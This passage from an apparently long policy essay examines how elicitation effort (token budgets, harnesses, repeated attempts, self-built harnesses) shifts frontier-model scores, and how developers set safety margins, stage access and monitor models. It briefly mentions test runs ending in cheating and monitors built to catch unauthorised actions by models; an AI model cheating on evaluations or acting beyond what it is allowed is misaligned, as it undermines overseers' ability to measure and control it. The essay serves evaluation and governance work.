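A single score also doesn't show how much computing the tester allowed. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. The benchmarks covered software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. A simple harness replaced old turns with a summary and let the model submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

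Resubmitting helped on every benchmark, but the benefit of more tokens varied. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks compute helps most where an agent can check its own work. The feedback in a test should therefore match what users will have, since a hacker can see whether a break-in worked but a patient usually can't tell whether a diagnosis is right.

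A fixed token limit affects long tasks most, because it cuts them off first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. For current frontier models, raising the limit from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon at 80% success from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend in time horizons over the past year's models was also about 60% steeper with the larger limit, so a tester who keeps the same limit from year to year will underestimate both the newest models and the speed of progress.

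A model that fails after using up its token budget would not necessarily have succeeded with a larger one. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on joint international testing, describes a model that regularly used up its tokens on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Its success rate barely rose in simulations of much larger budgets, which suggests that it was using the tokens on approaches that didn't work. Plotting the score at several budgets distinguishes a model that has stalled from one that was still making progress when the test stopped.

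The plot also helps a tester decide when to stop, since AISI points out that a very high budget can waste tokens. AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, which it would set by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve have stopped getting harder as compute increases. A tester could, for example, stop when the model solves no new task after two successive doublings of the budget. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit or a cap on turns can also flatten the curve, so the tester has to rule those out first.

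METR has a rule for when a tester can stop working on the harness. The tester first fixes every spurious failure on the development set, then deals with all the other major kinds of failure, or with the five most important if new kinds keep appearing. After that, the tester declares that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better. METR suggests checking this by having another team try.

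### What outside testers can add

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that a test team's failure to find a capability limits the risk only if the team is more capable than the adversaries it represents. A few dozen testers can't easily represent the public. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that each attempt has less than about a 1% chance of success, so some users in a large population could still succeed.

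Early access lets people with different habits test a model, but often for too short a time. METR had ten days with OpenAI's o1, which was not enough to clear up the model's spurious failures. A little work on the harness had raised o1's performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable, so METR couldn't confidently set an upper limit on what the model could do. Epoch AI also tested GPT-5.4 Pro before its release and did not find the FrontierMath solution that users later got from the same model.

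Bounties work best when the sponsor can name the task and a computer can check the answer, as Taelin's contest showed. But a prize may not attract many people, as Palisade found with its hacking contest. A bounty also doesn't help find an ability that the sponsor hasn't thought of. For that, it is better to give early access to people with their own problems to solve, especially if they have months to explore.

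### Letting models build their own harnesses

If a model could elicit its own abilities, a developer would need fewer outsiders. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested this on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, with three independent runs for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort. In each of these 27 lineages, a model wrote a complete harness, played five development games with it, and could rewrite it after receiving the scores and records. The model then went through a second round of play and rewriting. The researchers compared all three versions of the harness on the other 20 games, whose results the model never saw.

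The first harnesses ranged from useless to nearly perfect and averaged 24.5% on the held-out games. Two rounds of revision raised the average by 8.4 points on the development games but by only 2.8 on the held-out ones. The 95% confidence interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.4 to 7.4, so the revisions may not have raised that average at all.

That average includes large changes in both directions. One lineage with GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 29% to 54% after the model improved its memory and its use of actions. Another fell from 44% to 22% after the model cut the cost from $31 to $7 a game. Smaller changes may be noise, since ten runs of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of 4 points.

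No model left its harness unchanged, although the rules allowed it. Choosing whichever of the three versions did best on the development games would have raised the held-out gain to 4.5 points and reduced the number of lineages that got worse from 12 to 5. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule only after seeing the results, so it still needs a fresh test, but it takes almost no extra work to apply.

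Most of a model's ability can stay hidden when it runs in a harness it built itself. Claude Opus 5 averaged 40% on the held-out games in its own harnesses after two revisions, but it scores 100% in Tycho, a harness whose design people guided. Tycho's designers had used all the public games when choosing their method, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but that can hardly explain a 60-point gap. GPT-6 Astra scored between 93% and 98% in its own harnesses, slightly below the 99.9% it reached in a simple harness that preserved its reasoning.

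Having a model revise its own harness can also work less well than having it repeat the task. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, three models averaged 68.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with one attempt per task. The average rose to 72.3% when each model made five attempts and chose the best by its own judgment, without seeing test results. When each model instead used the same number of attempts to rewrite its harness, again without test results, the average was 67.4%, and GPT-5.4's score fell by more than five points.

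The result was the opposite on games, where GPT-5.6 Terra's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 21.1% to 38.2% when it could rewrite its memory, skills and tools during play. Rewriting only its memory raised the score to 25.9%, so most of the gain came from skills and tools. Here the model adapted to the game it was playing, whereas Lehmann and Vahdati asked for a harness that would work on other games. There is also less to gain on Terminal-Bench, because these models need only a command line and a short prompt for most of the tasks they can solve.

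A tester should compare any automated method with the same number of plain attempts. Letting a model write tools during a long, unfamiliar task is worthwhile, but its performance with a harness it wrote beforehand is a poor measure of its limits.

### What a report must disclose

All this work is of little use to readers who can't tell how much of it the tester did. Gringras and Salahshoor, whose audit found that papers rarely state even whether reasoning was on, propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its core consists of three disclosures:

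1. the exact version of the model;
2. the scope of the claim, which should match the level of model tested;
3. whether the model used reasoning, if it can.

They estimate this takes about 500 characters, or two sentences. The other items apply where relevant, and one covers how the program sampled the answers.

Small omissions matter because their effects can multiply. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of nine choices, such as the harness, the tools and the reasoning setting, each of which preserves 95% of a model's performance. Together they preserve 0.95⁹, or 63%. If each preserves 90%, only 39% is left. Real effects aren't independent, and a good choice can make up for a bad one elsewhere, so these figures only illustrate how losses can compound.

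The three core items would not have exposed the fault in the ARC-AGI-3 test. A report could have named GPT-5.6 Sol, stated its reasoning effort and limited its claim to that model, and readers still wouldn't have known that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning. A report meant to show what users might achieve needs more:

- what the harness kept from earlier turns, and which tools it offered;
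- the scores at several token budgets, and whether they were still rising at the largest;
- the number of attempts, and whether the model learned which ones were right;
- which tasks the tester used for tuning and which for the final score;
- how many runs ended in a refusal, a crash or cheating, and how the tester counted them;
- the rule for stopping, and the hours and money spent before reaching it.

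McFadyen and colleagues recommend the second and third of these, and add that anyone comparing generations of models should give them the same budgets. METR asks for a written explanation of every test run that scored below the maximum.

Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that a checklist can't reveal what authors choose not to state. METR's guidelines go further by letting a third party read the transcripts of the final test. For each failed run, the reviewer can check whether the tester explained the failure and whether the rules allowed the tester to leave it unfixed.

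## Release decisions when later discoveries are expected

Even a developer who tests a model thoroughly has to decide whether to release it before knowing what users will get out of it. Suppose the developer sets a threshold score above which the model would be too dangerous to release without extra safeguards, and the model scores below it. Releasing the model without those safeguards could still be dangerous, because the danger depends on the score that users reach later.

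A safety margin is an allowance for that later rise. The developer adds a margin *m* to the measured score *S* and treats the model as dangerous if

*S* + *m* ≥ *T*,

where *T* is the threshold.

### How wide a margin would have been enough

GPT-5.6 Sol is a convenient example because its weights stayed the same while its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to about 99%. If a score of 50% had meant danger, the right decision would have been to add safeguards, because users went well past that score. The table shows what a developer would have decided with three different margins.

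| Score before release | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 25 points | Margin of 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3%, official harness | 23.3%: release | 38.3%: release | 53.3%: add safeguards |
| 38.3%, with two settings | 48.3%: release | 63.3%: add safeguards | 78.3%: add safeguards |

The margin had to be at least 36.7 points starting from the official score, but only 11.7 points starting from the better test. Turning on two ordinary settings therefore reduced the margin needed by 25 points, and unlike a wide margin, it wouldn't have held back any harmless model. With a margin of 40 points, for example, the developer would also restrict a model that scores 12% and that no amount of work could lift above 30%.

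The right width depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *C* be the cost of restricting the model, *L* the loss if users push an unrestricted model past the threshold, and *q* the chance that they do. Restricting the model is worthwhile if *qL* > *C*, or

*q* > *C*/*L*.

If the loss would be 100 times the cost of restricting the model, the developer should restrict it unless *q*, the probability that later gains exceed the margin, is below 1%.

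Nobody has the data to work out how wide the margin should be. In the six main cases where the gap is given in percentage points, it ranged from about 16 points for GPT-3 to 86 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a 40-point margin would have covered only two of them. But these cases became known because their gains were large, so they overstate the usual gap.

The 50% threshold is arbitrary because winning a puzzle game harms nobody, so the benchmark can only illustrate the arithmetic. Company frameworks instead base their thresholds on what people could do with a model. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Tests measure only proxies for that help, and a model that answers questions about laboratory work may still be of little use to someone doing it.

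A game also shows the player at once whether a move worked, which makes it easy to improve a harness. Hacking is similar in this respect, but someone trying to make a biological weapon has no such quick check, so later gains there may be smaller. However, people who get better results on harmful tasks have no reason to post them on a leaderboard, and the developer may never hear of them.

### What the frameworks require

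According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's earlier testing method included spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between the model and a dangerous capability. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both with general requirements to match the efforts of likely adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results. It explained that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough for it to specify how large the buffer should be.

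The old rules had also been hard to follow. In an October 2024 entry on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and picking the best of several answers. In one domain, it hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. But Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, so one overlooked technique could have used up most of a sixfold buffer.

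Anthropic's rules became looser still in 2026. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, Anthropic could release a model with existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Earlier versions had also committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, and now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It contains no explicit rule on elicitation. Anthropic promises only to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations.

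OpenAI's framework is more specific. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, tells testers to use the model's highest settings, the best harnesses available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also try fine-tuning the model. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It promises to allow for this uncertainty but doesn't say by how much.

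The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to include a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and for capability gains after the assessment. Their testers must also be at least as skilled at elicitation as the relevant misusers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, summarises how the company meets the Code. It commits OpenAI to "appropriate safety margins", again without a number, and gives the example of treating a model as over a threshold when tests can't rule that out. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for a release might stop holding.

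The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used an alert threshold, a lower score meant to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next tests. The threshold accounts for both later gains and the testing schedule, since a developer who tests more often needs a smaller margin.

The companies also make assumptions about who might misuse a model. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, it considers a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. OpenAI's testers try to match whichever adversary its threat model describes.

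These assumptions can mislead a tester if they include the novice doing all the elicitation alone. A novice can download a harness that an expert built, just as LLaMA's users downloaded long-context models that others had prepared. Testers should therefore assume that even the least skilled misuser has the best public tools, and OpenAI's rule about harnesses has this effect.

Repeat testing under OpenAI's framework covers any "new or updated deployment" that might reach a new threshold. Its examples include allowing users to fine-tune a model, releasing the weights and adding significant features, all of which are changes that OpenAI makes itself. They don't include an outsider's new harness for an unchanged model, though OpenAI also promises to follow new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed".

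Anthropic reviews its publicly released models mainly on a schedule, publishing a Risk Report that covers all of them, including old ones, every three to six months. It also publishes analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model, but a user's discovery doesn't automatically prompt an extra analysis. Even the shortest interval between reports, three months, is much longer than the two days that Taelin's entrants needed.

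### What a developer can still do after release

Staged access means letting a small group use a model before everyone else. Suppose 1,000 testers each make one independent attempt at a dangerous task and all fail. The developer can then be 95% confident that an attempt succeeds less than about 0.3% of the time. The developer should therefore expect at most about three successes if another 1,000 people each make an attempt, but could see 3,000 if a million people do. Expanding access slowly limits how bad the first surprise can be. However, the estimate is too reassuring if the later users have different skills or aims from the testers.

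OpenAI used both a margin and staged access with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, which means finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI then delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Further tests had confirmed the rating by 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), so in this case waiting for proof before adding safeguards would have been a mistake.

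OpenAI then staged access to the capability as well as to the model. It planned to open Astra's advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers, and later to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the model as broadly deployed by 10 September, with extra restrictions. This arrangement gives the public most of the model's uses early, but the developer learns less from the public about the restricted uses.

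Outside evaluators could learn more with longer access before release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that AI companies host outside evaluators and give them the kind of access employees have, and writes that Anthropic has begun to do so. They would have far more time than the ten days METR had with o1.

A developer can also delay a release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that it also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time for security and alignment, not as a margin for later elicitation, but a pause also gives testers more time.

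After release, the developer can rerun its danger tests whenever someone publishes a harness, tool or fine-tuning method that clearly beats its own. A method that works on games or coding may also work on hacking, so rerunning the tests is the most direct response to the cases in earlier sections. The developer has to include older models still in use, since a new method may also work on them, as YaRN did on LLaMA.

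Monitoring is less suited to finding new capabilities. OpenAI's monitors are designed to detect misuse and unauthorised actions by the model, so they would probably not have flagged the person who first got GPT-3 to build a website. Monitoring also uses a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's research runs adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity being monitored. In the same document, OpenAI says it will revise the Preparedness Framework, mainly to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release.

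Finally, a developer can restrict a feature or withdraw the model. This works best soon after a discovery, before customers depend on the model. It does little if rival models can do the same thing, as with Brian's hypergraph problem.

Most of these responses depend on the developer running the model on its own computers.

| Response | Model run by its developer | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
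| Staged access | Possible | Possible only before the weights are public |
| Retesting | Can lead to new limits | Can lead only to warnings and changes in later models |
| Monitoring | Covers all use on the developer's servers | Misses private use |
| Restriction or withdrawal | Stops further use | Can't reach existing copies |

A developer who publishes weights must therefore rely almost entirely on the margin chosen before release. That margin has to cover not only prompts and harnesses but also changes inside the model, like those LLaMA's users made to its position encoding.

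### Wide margins or early public use

Supporters of wide margins argue that people usually discover more capabilities after release, so a developer who acts on the measured score will nearly always underestimate what the model can do. OpenAI's description of its own results as a lower bound supports this. A developer can later relax a restriction that proves unnecessary, but can't undo a successful attack or recall published weights. The company testing a model also usually wants to release it, so a margin fixed in advance protects against optimistic judgement.

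Opponents reply that a wide margin catches too many models to be useful. With a threshold of 50% and a margin of 40 points, a developer would restrict every model that scored 10% or more. These restrictions burden legitimate users. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's safeguards may interrupt defensive security work and even long tasks that seem unrelated to security. Caution by one company may also achieve little. Anthropic argues that if responsible developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

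Opponents also argue that public use is the best way to learn what a model can do, as Amodei's remark about reaching a million people suggests. The person who found that GPT-3 could build websites posted the discovery on Twitter, and nobody was harmed. But the first person to discover a new way of attacking power stations might not tell the developer, and the public would then learn of the ability only after people had been harmed.

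The two sides are partly talking about different problems. A margin is added to a test score, so it can't protect anyone from an ability that nobody has thought of testing. Wider use is the main way to find those abilities, which is a good reason to release models in stages even when every known danger looks remote. For a known and severe danger, such as help with biological weapons, developers already know what to test and don't need public use to reveal it. The case for a wide margin is much stronger there, and opponents who find it too restrictive would do better to call for more thorough elicitation, which reduces the margin needed without adding risk.
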